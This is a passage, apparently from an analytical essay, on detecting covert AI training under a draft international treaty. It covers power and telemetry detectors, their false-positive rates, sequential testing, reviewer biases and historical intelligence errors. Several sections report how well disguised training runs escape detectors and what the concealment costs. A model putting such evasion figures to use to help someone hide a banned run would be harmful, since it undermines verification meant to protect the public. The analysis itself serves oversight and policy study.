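Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect detectors to keep their advantage. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because it has to calculate how each parameter should change. The argument is sound but limited, because the monitor doesn't measure how much text is processed. An inference job that handles three times as much text would use about the same energy, so the classifier still has to rely on patterns over time. The classifier also needs accurate readings, but whoever controls a machine's software could falsify them, and the hardware protection that would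 prevent this has not been built yet.

### Readings from outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid the problem of forged readings by using their own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of programs unrelated to AI. The detector sorted recordings into these three classes with 97% accuracy, including for AI models it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell only slightly when they discarded most of the samples, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

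An accuracy figure does not determine the false-positive rate. At 97% accuracy, the detector misclassified roughly 30 of the 930 recordings, and 420 of the 930 were not training. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the mistakes was an innocent recording classed as training, to about 7%, if all of them were. With one decision per site, a 7% rate would produce about 700 false alarms among 10,000 sites. The detector's average score was lower, at 0.955, when each class counted equally. The two smaller classes contain all the innocent work, so the lower score is weak evidence that innocent recordings were harder to classify.

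In all the inference recordings, the GPU processed prompts without generating any text. The study therefore has no recordings of a chatbot writing its answers, which is a large part of an AI data centre's work.

Another 680 recordings were of training disguised by one of four methods. When tested on a method absent from its own training data, the detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the methods and between 48% and 88% for the fourth, depending on the AI model. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth method to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set that rule's threshold so that it reclassified no innocent recording in their collection. The absence of added false alarms there therefore does not indicate how often the rule would flag other innocent work.

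Figures like these also change when one paper cites another. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises. In Rahman and Tajdari's own paper, 98.2% is the accuracy on all windows together, and the averages for unfamiliar disguises are lower, at 95.2% and 92.2%.

Putting a probe on every GPU would take a lot of work at a site with thousands of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose a single meter on the whole facility's power supply. In large-scale training, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and in changing combinations.

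The rhythm in the power readings drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, which makes it hard for simple methods to detect. One method that looked for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of training when the rhythm was steady but 23% after moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their detector splits the power readings into short frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the slowly changing path of frequencies that stands out most overall. If that path scores above a threshold, the detector reports training. At every level of drift they tested, it detected at least 96% of training in five-minute windows, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

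All of these results come from simulation. The model of training power uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. They also set the false-positive rate of 1% per window, by choosing the threshold that 1% of simulated innocent windows would exceed. A real building would exceed that threshold more often if its lawful work had a stronger rhythm than the simulated work. A theoretical benchmark given the exact statistics of both kinds of simulated power detected every training window, so the detector has little room to improve in simulation. It is still unclear how closely real buildings resemble the simulated ones.

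The best-hidden runs escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows. Combining weak evidence across windows caught 87% of these runs within a day, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 0.1% of innocent runs. In a small training experiment, such concealment required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

The combined test is designed to keep the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long it runs. But after months of innocent work at a site, the test is slow to detect training when it starts, so an authority would have to restart the test regularly. If it did so every day at 10,000 sites, it could expect up to ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, against four or five true ones. A single year-long test per site would give at most ten false alarms a year, but would probably miss most violators.

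| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Readings from the chip | Current to one GPU | Power to a facility |
| Data | 1,404 real runs | 930 real recordings, plus 680 disguised | Simulated |
| One case | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Headline result | 98.9% of training detected | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Between 0 and about 7%, going by the accuracy | 1%, by choice of threshold |
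| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% per window, 87% within a day |

### Why a precision of 97% falls below 2%

Rahman and Tajdari also report a precision of 97.4%, meaning that almost every alarm in their test was true. Precision depends on how common training is in the data, so a buyer can't assume that this figure will hold in the field. About 62% of the study's runs were training, and the published rates imply that training filled about 54% of the scored windows. Flagging those windows at random would have given a precision of about 54%.

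The next table keeps the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the share of cases that are training. It generously assumes that the classifier reaches one verdict per site per year with this accuracy.

| Share of cases that are training | Where that share applies | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | The test windows | 97.4% |
| 10% | | 78% |
| 1% | | 25% |
| 0.5% | 50 violators among 10,000 sites | 14% |
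| 0.05% | The running example | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 violator among 10,000 sites | 0.3% |

At the running example's base rate, the classifier would flag about 306 innocent sites and 4.9 violators. The classifier is the same in the first row and the fifth. Researchers need many examples of training in a test set to measure sensitivity, so a published precision will nearly always be far too high for a population in which violations are rare. Readers should recalculate the precision for that population from the paper's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

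The same correction applies to scores. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each window contains training. If a score of 99% is accurate for the mix of training and other windows in the test set, the same evidence at a site from the running example corresponds to a probability of about 4%. An interface that showed an official 99% for that site would be seriously misleading.

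Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would want a low alarm threshold, to catch every run even if that means more false positives. This would not be worthwhile if violations were undisguised. The classifier already catches 4.9 of the 5 violators on average, so a lower threshold could catch at most a small fraction of one more violator a year, while each extra percentage point of false positives would flag another 100 innocent sites. The suggestion makes more sense if violators disguise their work, because the classifier would then detect only 43% of them and miss nearly three of the five.

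Sensitivity and the false-positive rate will be the same in the field as in the test only if the guilty and innocent cases are similar in both, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would be.

### Training is not prohibited training

All three detectors are designed to detect training, but most training would be lawful under the draft treaty, either because it is small or because the inspectors have approved it. The draft requires no permission for training below 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 would take about 2,800 hours to reach. Rahman and Tajdari's entire collection took about 117 GPU-hours, so none of the 867 training runs that the classifier learned to recognise would have been large enough to need approval, let alone break the ban.

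Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,995 innocent sites train small or approved models at some point in the year. A perfect detector of training would flag all 2,000 along with the five violators, for a precision of 0.25%. Better classification could not raise that precision, because the 2,000 innocent sites would in fact be training models.

One remedy is to have each site declare what it does. If a site has declared only inference, any large training run there at least makes the declaration false. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this situation. Their innocent facility runs some small training jobs in the background, which use only a small part of its power. They acknowledge that at a site permitted to run larger jobs, their detector would also detect the permitted training and could not tell how big each run was.

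The draft separates lawful from banned training by the size of the run, so it matters whether an energy meter can measure that size. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies, so the same energy reading can correspond to quite different numbers of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines this variation using measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Even for one type of arithmetic, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying.

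Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a ratio, β, which is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do at full capacity in the same time. Hidden work can use no more energy than honest work could have used, and it must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of these two limits. In the worst case it was 1.16, which means that the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to the machine's whole declared capacity. (The ratio can exceed one because a chip performs some types of arithmetic faster than others.) That figure is an upper bound, and in an experiment they hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

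The worst case falls to 0.059 on the further assumptions that the inspector can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions and that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads the researchers measured. No method of observing the operating conditions is ready for use yet, and without one, rerunning the declared work leaves β at about 1.

The researchers measured single GPUs and have no version of the bound for a whole facility. As a rough illustration, suppose the same ratios held for a site with 1,000 H100s, which needs about 12 days at full capacity to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit. Hidden work would pass the limit in about a month at 0.41 of capacity, and in about 200 days at 0.059, the ratio most favourable to detection.

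β also describes a particular balance between the two kinds of error. The calculation clears every site whose energy use an honest operator could conceivably have produced, so its false-positive rate is zero if the measured ranges are right. An authority could detect smaller amounts of hidden work by setting a tighter limit, but it would then flag honest operators whose lawful work happened to need more energy.

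### Lawful work that looks like training

Even at a site where all training is forbidden, a detector can mistake other work for training. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory across 286 configurations of inference and similar non-training work. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was in the range typical of training, so a simple rule based on that ratio would misclassify them. They therefore built their classifier to use changes over time as well.

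Other kinds of work can also resemble training in how they change over time, as Kimpson and colleagues found in a further simulation. They built three more elaborate classifiers that separated training from inference perfectly, and set each to a false-positive rate of 1%. They then tested the classifiers on five kinds of work that are not training, including inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and the cycling of a chip's own power controller. Every classifier flagged each kind of work at least 97% of the time.

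The 1% false-positive rate was accurate only for the kinds of innocent work the researchers had used to set it, and was almost useless for other kinds. Better software would not fix this, because a meter records only power. If two kinds of work produce the same pattern of power use, any detector that uses only power data will flag both equally often.

Such patterns may well occur in practice. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that only process prompts, under steady demand, and large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model. They also found a slow oscillation on a real A100, caused by the card's power management. In a large cluster, they expect this effect to shrink relative to training because the cards' controllers are not synchronized.

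Nobody has measured how many lawful sites run work of this kind, and such sites could account for most false positives. If 1 innocent site in 100 did so regularly, the detector would flag about 97 innocent sites a year for this reason alone, nearly as many as all the false alarms in the running example. The same sites would trigger alarms every year. An authority could list the known sources of false signals at each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but it would need access to the hardware, and ignoring those signals would lower the detector's sensitivity.

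### Sites that nobody monitors

A detector never scores unlisted sites, so its measured miss rate leaves out violations there. If two of the five violators in the running example used such sites, the detector would catch 95% of the other three, or 57% of all violators. Precision would also fall from 4.5% to 2.8%, because the monitored population would contain three violators instead of five.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million as well, so a list might miss only on the order of a million chips.

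Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into. But a million chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, any of which could carry out a banned run. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers facilities that house only 15% of the chips. An official list should be much better, because Epoch AI focused on the largest sites and a treaty authority would have declarations from member states.

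Smaller data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw well under 10 megawatts and could still complete a banned run.

The number of places to search also grows as the size threshold falls. The survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity as a data centre of that size. Steady demand does not distinguish it either, since cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated buildings have the same pattern.

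These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. According to the survey, if owners actively conceal their sites, nobody can rule out the existence of facilities with the capacity of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

Unlisted sites could account for far more than 5% of violations, even though they hold only about 5% of the chips (1 million of 20.2 million), because someone planning a forbidden run has a strong reason to use chips that nobody is watching. The chip count is therefore not a miss rate. Some violations, such as forbidden research into more efficient training, may involve no site of this kind. These are more naturally counted by person or project, and a sensitivity measured on GPU workloads doesn't indicate how many of them an authority would find.

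## Confirming an alarm before anyone acts on it

An authority can check the detector's alarms before acting on them. It could run the software at every site it monitors and send inspectors only where the software raises an alarm, just as doctors follow a positive screening result with a better test.

### A second test for flagged sites

In the running example, the detector flags about 105 sites a year, of which 4.75 are violators and 100 are innocent. Suppose an inspection confirms 90% of violators and 2% of innocent sites. The inspectors would then confirm about 4.3 violators and 2 innocent sites, so precision would rise from 4.5% to about 68%. Sensitivity would fall from 95% to 85.5% (95% × 90%), because a violator now escapes if either test misses it.

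Likelihood ratios give the same answer. The inspection's ratio is 90% ÷ 2% = 45, and multiplying it by the detector's ratio of 95 gives 4,275. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 9,995 by 4,275 gives odds of about 2.1 to 1. Reversing the order of the tests would not change this result, but inspectors would have to visit 10,000 sites instead of 105.

Even 105 visits may be too many. Under the 2025 draft treaty, no country has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year, so if all the sites were in two countries, inspectors could visit only 40 of the 105. A cheaper step in between would have to clear the other 65. Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence of such steps in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The authority first asks the operator for an explanation, then investigates the suspicious facility with more analysts and more frequent sampling, and only then asks for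 more intrusive access, such as permission to read the operator's code. (Whether it may also halt a site's work in the meantime depends on the error rates it is willing to accept.)

Inspectors will also clear about one violator every two years. A flagged site that passes its inspection still has a 0.5% chance of being a violator, ten times the base rate, so the authority has some reason to keep watching it.

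### When the same thing misleads both tests

Like the 80% precision for the customs list, the 68% figure assumes independent errors. But inspectors visit only flagged sites, and most of the innocent ones were flagged because something about their lawful work looks like training. It may look like training to the inspectors too. If the inspection wrongly confirmed 30% of these lookalikes, it would confirm about 30 innocent sites along with the 4.3 violators, and precision would be only about 12%.

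The authority needs to measure the inspection's false-positive rate at innocent sites that the detector has already flagged, because a trial at ordinary sites would not reveal the problem. Lookalikes make up 1% of innocent sites, so an inspection that wrongly confirms 30% of them and 1.7% of all other innocent sites has an overall false-positive rate of about 2%. Testing twenty flagged innocent sites would be enough to notice a difference this large, since inspectors would wrongly confirm about six at a rate of 30% and probably none or one at 2%. Repeating the same inspection would help little, because a site whose activity looks like training in March for a lasting reason will look the same in April.

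To find a better second test, the authority can list the innocent causes of an alarm and identify which of them would also cause a false positive in each proposed test. The table shows this comparison for a detector that uses power readings.

| Innocent cause of a power alarm | Check that the same cause could mislead | Check with a different source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk inference in regular batches | Network traffic, since the chips also exchange data in a regular cycle | Rerunning part of the declared job |
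| Cryptocurrency mining | Chip temperature | Examining the mining output |
| Oscillation in a chip's power controller | A second power meter | Network traffic |
| Approved training | Any physical sensor | The record of approvals |

Some of these checks are easier than others. According to Baker and colleagues, verifying a mining operation's output takes little time and doesn't require repeating the computation. Rerunning an AI job requires a computing centre that both governments trust not to leak the operator's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". The survey considers physical inspections feasible immediately if governments grant access. It also suggests temporary access to an operator's code, which would give the authority correctly labelled examples of that site's lawful work.

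Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The grouping mostly reflects what a verifier would have to trust in each case. It is a good guide to whether a violator who defeats one layer could also defeat another, but a weaker guide to whether two layers could raise the same false alarm, because a network tap and a power meter could both respond to the same batch of lawful inference. An employee's explanation of the job could also be wrong or dishonest, but the chips' pattern of activity would not be the cause.

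Shared causes can also trigger alarms at many sites at once. Pollanen mentions seasonal shifts and large gatherings as events that affect many innocent people under surveillance at the same time. Inspectors could similarly receive a year's worth of false alarms in a week if a heat wave changed the power use of hundreds of data centres.

### Requiring agreement or acting on any alarm

If inspectors visit only flagged sites, the authority acts only when both tests are positive. An authority more worried about misses could act when either test is positive, but it would then have to inspect the unflagged sites too. The table compares these two rules with a third, which adds another test as accurate as the inspection and requires any two of the three to be positive.

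| Rule | Violators caught, of 5 | Innocent sites flagged | Precision | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% | 0 |
| Both agree, errors independent | 4.3 | 2 | 68% | 105 |
| Both agree, 30% of lookalikes confirmed | 4.3 | 30 | 12% | 105 |
| Either one, errors independent | 4.98 | 298 | 1.6% | 9,900 |
| Any two of three, errors independent | 4.9 | 8 | 38% | 10,000 |

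Compared with requiring both tests to be positive, acting on either one would catch about one more violator every year and a half and flag nearly 300 more innocent sites a year. The two-out-of-three rule limits both missed violators and false alarms, but it requires testing nearly every site more than once. It also becomes less reliable if the authority keeps adding tests without raising the number that must agree. Pollanen's rule of any 15 matches out of 1,000 has this problem.

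Correlated errors have opposite effects on the two simpler rules. If the same innocent sites trigger both tests, requiring agreement protects them less, while acting on either test flags fewer sites in total. If the same violators escape both tests, acting on either test catches less than the 99.5% of violators shown in the table, and a skilled violator would try to escape both.

### The weakest route

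A violator also chooses where to break the rules. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, each a claim that the authority has to check:

- operators describe their declared work accurately;
- the declared work is permitted;
- known clusters do no undeclared work;
- no large clusters exist outside the declarations.

A violator has to get past the checks on only one of these claims, and a rational violator will pick the claim whose checks are least likely to detect the violation. The system's probability of detecting a violation is therefore about equal to the probability for that claim.

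Suppose the authority has a 90% chance of detecting false descriptions, 95% for forbidden declared work, 85.5% for undeclared work at known clusters and 40% for a secret cluster. The average is 78%, but a violator who knows these figures will build a secret cluster and face a 40% chance of detection. That chance would stay the same even if a better power detector let the authority catch 95% of undeclared work at known clusters.

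Baker and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this argument. A violator may accept a higher risk of detection and misuse an existing cluster because a secret one would cost much more. A violator may also split the work between a declared site and a secret one so that neither amount looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit. The argument also assumes that violators choose a route knowing the detection probabilities at least roughly, so it does not apply to a careless developer who miscounts its operations.

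This is a reason to prefer evidence that covers every route. A whistleblower could report a false declaration or a secret cluster equally well. If a whistleblower programme had an independent 50% chance of exposing any violation, the chance of detecting a violation through the weakest route in the example would rise from 40% to 70%. The 50% is invented, and Baker and colleagues consider the real effectiveness of such programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, but a project that automated more of its research would need fewer people.

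### Watching until the evidence is strong enough

Unlike a one-time inspection, a power meter produces new readings all year. A sequential test uses them as they arrive and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong. Careless sequential testing multiplies false alarms. If an authority repeated an ordinary test with a 1% false-positive rate after every reading until it produced an alarm, each innocent site would have thousands of chances to be wrongly flagged.

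An anytime-valid test avoids this by setting one false-positive limit for the whole observation, however long it lasts. Suppose a meter labels each five-minute window as rhythmic or irregular, and 60% of windows are rhythmic during training but only 20% during innocent work. The test then works as follows.

1. Each site starts with a score of 1.
2. After a rhythmic window, the software multiplies the score by 60% ÷ 20% = 3.
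3. After an irregular window, it multiplies the score by 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5.
4. It raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 1 divided by the chosen limit. For a limit of 0.1%, that is 1,000.

During training, the score typically reaches 1,000 after about 20 windows, or 100 minutes.

Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the site is innocent. Here the average is 20% × 3 + 80% × 0.5 = 1. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio like the ones above. An innocent site's score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and always bets at fair odds. No rule for when to stop can raise that gambler's average above 1. If more than one innocent site in 1,000 reached a score of 1,000, stopping there would produce an average above 1, so at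 most one in 1,000 can ever reach it. The general result is Ville's inequality, which the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) says the authority may even stop for an unplanned reason, such as an order from a superior, provided the decision depends only on past data.

This freedom somewhat reduces the power to detect violations. An authority that fixes a schedule of checks in advance can often detect more with the same data, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes for medical trials. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes an intermediate option, in which the tester commits to a final date in exchange for a threshold lower than 1,000. The tester can still stop early, but continuing past that date may push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

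A larger problem is that the test reacts slowly when training begins after months of lawful work, because windows of lawful work lower the score. In this example, one day of lawful work would typically leave the score near 10^−42. If a site did lawful work for 100 days and then began training, the score would take about 88 days of training to reach 1,000, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete a banned run in 12 days.

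The obvious remedy, resetting every score to 1 each morning, gives each innocent site a new chance of up to 0.1% of a false alarm every day. If the days are independent and the chance is the full 0.1% each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. The 0.1% limit still holds for each day, but an official who reads it as a yearly figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

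The authority can keep the yearly limit by dividing it among the 365 days, which raises the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 365,000. In the example, detection would then take about 35 windows (just under three hours) instead of 20. The extra delay is minor when training is easy to recognise. A well-hidden run might never produce enough evidence in a single day, so the authority could divide the limit again and add a second set of tests that restart each month.

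Multiplying evidence across windows can also cause a false alarm if the windows are not independent. In Kimpson and colleagues' version, the software ranks each window's score against 5,000 simulated innocent windows and converts the rank *p* into an e-value of 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A window with a median score multiplies the total by about 0.7, and one with a score that only 1% of innocent windows would match multiplies it by 5. Suppose a lawful batch job produces five windows of the latter kind in a row. Together they multiply the total by 3,125, so an innocent site would pass the 1,000 threshold in 25 minutes because the test counted one misunderstanding as five separate pieces of evidence. Kimpson and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes independent windows and that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated. They advise calibrating the test on each facility's own training-free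 records.

The same method can combine different kinds of evidence. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* shows that e-values from separate trials of the same hypothesis can be multiplied without losing the limit on false alarms, so the meter's total could be multiplied by a factor based on an inspection's result. That factor would have to average at most 1 among innocent sites that had already raised an alarm, so the inspection would again have to be tested on lookalikes.

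### Human reviewers

A person will probably review the evidence at some stage. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. A fixed program requires its designers to foresee every case. Human auditors can devise new tests during an audit, but they may leave with an operator's secrets. AI agents could also improvise, and their memory could be erased afterwards, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when such agents would be reliable enough. Any reviewer has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, just as the software does.

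People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The problem may be worse for extremely rare targets. For *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The base rate in the running example is 0.05%, which is below even that lower threshold.

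Part of the effect is a change in caution. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says that rarity typically lowers both correct detections and false alarms, much as raising an alarm threshold would. Haste may also contribute. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer. Someone reviewing a computing site would have hours or days and could revise a draft, so the laboratory figures probably overstate the risk of a miss. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so experience does not fully prevent it.

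The order of the checks therefore matters more for people than for software. Reviewers see about 21 innocent sites for each violator if they review the detector's alarms before any inspection, but more violators than innocent sites if they review only the sites that an inspection has confirmed. If they missed 30% of violators in the first case and 7% in the second, as in the laboratory, the programme would catch about 60% of violators with review before inspection and 80% with review after it.

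Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe one success relevant to staged testing. When experimenters asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, the effect disappeared, but people then picked a suspect in every image. When other experimenters added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a target, the effect came back.

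Becker and colleagues had more success with known examples. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and found more of the rare targets when the experimenters mixed in extra images containing a T and gave feedback after each one. False alarms stayed low, although an earlier experiment with a similar method had increased them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The benefit depended on how closely the examples matched the real targets, so reviewers who practised on undisguised training runs might get no better at noticing disguised ones.

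A second reviewer may help, but the evidence is mixed. A second look by the same person is not an independent test. In an experiment in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw the same images twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if their misses were random.

Reviewers can also err by trusting the software too much. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without weighing other evidence, and to overlook a problem when the computer raises no warning, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a reviewer simply agrees with the detector in 30% of cases and is as accurate as the inspection in the rest. That reviewer would confirm about 31 of the 100 false alarms, and precision would be about 12%, the same as with the lookalikes. To limit this, the authority can have reviewers record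 a judgement of the underlying evidence before they see the detector's score.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

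The five reported launches had the same cause, so the later ones added little to the evidence of the first. The radar was valuable because reflected sunlight could not mislead it in the same way. Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was a sound argument about prior probability, but it would also have led him to doubt a real attack with five missiles. An authority that relied on a reviewer's sense of what is plausible would likewise be prone to doubt a real violation if the project looked too small or too strange.

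## What it costs to act against an innocent target or to miss a guilty one

Even after every check, an authority will sometimes act against an innocent site and sometimes fail to act against a violator. The harm from a wrongful action depends mostly on what the action is. In the running example, about 100 innocent sites trigger alarms each year. A written inquiry would give each of them an unnecessary letter to answer, whereas a missile strike would destroy its data centre.

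### Six responses, from a question to a strike

An authority could choose among at least six responses, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What an innocent target loses | What the enforcer loses by being wrong | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Staff time and some confidential details | A little goodwill | Almost entirely |
| Inspection | Days of disruption, and perhaps secret code, models or customer data | One of the year's limited inspections, and some of the host's cooperation | The disruption yes, a leak no |
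| Temporary halt of computing | Income, deadlines and customers | Operators' cooperation, and perhaps compensation | Mostly, if the halt is short |
| Sanctions | Trade, suppliers, finance and reputation | Its own trade, and allies' support in the next case | Slowly |
| Sabotage | Equipment or months of work, perhaps without learning why | Secret cyber tools, and safety from retaliation in kind | Partly |
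| Military strike | Lives, buildings, and services that relied on the site | Legal standing, lives if the target retaliates, and perhaps the agreement itself | No |

The order is only approximate. For a company whose main asset is an unreleased model, a leak of the model's parameters by an inspector would do more damage than the loss of a week's computing.

A query puts little burden on an innocent operator, but it warns a guilty one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a query must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in 1.2 days, so a violator could finish a banned run and delete the evidence before the explanation was due. A challenge inspection is faster once the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours, and officials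 may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

A temporary halt would stop the run. If each of the 100 innocent sites has 1,000 chips that would otherwise earn $2 an hour each, halting each site for five days would cost the operators a total of $24 million a year. That is a modest sum for an industry of this size, though a hospital or bank that depended on one of the sites could lose far more than what it pays to rent the chips. A strike would kill people and cost much more money. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, striking a single site with 10,000 of them would destroy over $300 million of chips.

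One version of the treaty would require shutdowns without any finding of guilt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires operators to power off their hardware whenever the inspectorate decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance about how it is used. An innocent site could therefore lose its computing because its unusual workload was hard to classify.

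### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, later described the information as "solid gold" (interview excerpted in van Heijst, *Spy vs Spy*, 2018). Secretary of State Warren Christopher publicly called it "reliable" (The Independent, *US cargo threat*). It pointed to about two dozen of the ship's 782 containers (New York Times article reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, *The Yinhe Incident*, 2008).

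The Americans hesitated over whether to ask China first. Tkacik recalled that the CIA feared asking would give the Chinese time to get rid of the evidence. Diplomats did raise the matter privately, but China denied that the chemicals were aboard and then made the dispute public. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which by China's account drifted for more than 20 days while its crew ran short of fresh water. Saudi and Chinese officials finally opened the containers at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. The first suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and the teams found no chemicals in any of the others.

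The State Department admitted that the search had found nothing (Los Angeles Times, *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). China demanded an apology and $13 million (Los Angeles Times, *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). The United States refused both, saying it had acted in good faith.

It also lost credibility on other matters. Washington had recently imposed sanctions over alleged Chinese sales of missile parts to Pakistan, and Beijing now argued that the intelligence behind those sanctions could be just as wrong. Tkacik said Chinese officials cited the Yinhe for years as a reason not to listen to American accusations, although he considered China's record on weapons exports highly problematic at the time. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, worried that the error would make his own side "super-cautious".

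Nobody has settled why the intelligence was wrong. Some American officials insisted privately that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals. Others suspected that China had planted the information to embarrass Washington. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, gave a third explanation in Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. His sources told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped them from leaving. If so, the informants had correctly reported a plan that was never carried out. A detector that relies on chip purchases or reservations of computing time could make the same mistake, because such records can show that someone planned a large run but not that it took place.

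The Yinhe was easier to clear than a computing site would be. Inspectors could open every container on the ship, but a completed computation leaves nothing similar to inspect. An operator accused of a prohibited run last month would have to rely on logs, which a suspicious government may believe are forged.

### Al-Shifa, 1998, and Iraq, 2003

On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the plant. The CIA said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also alleged that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to Iraq's chemical weapons programme.

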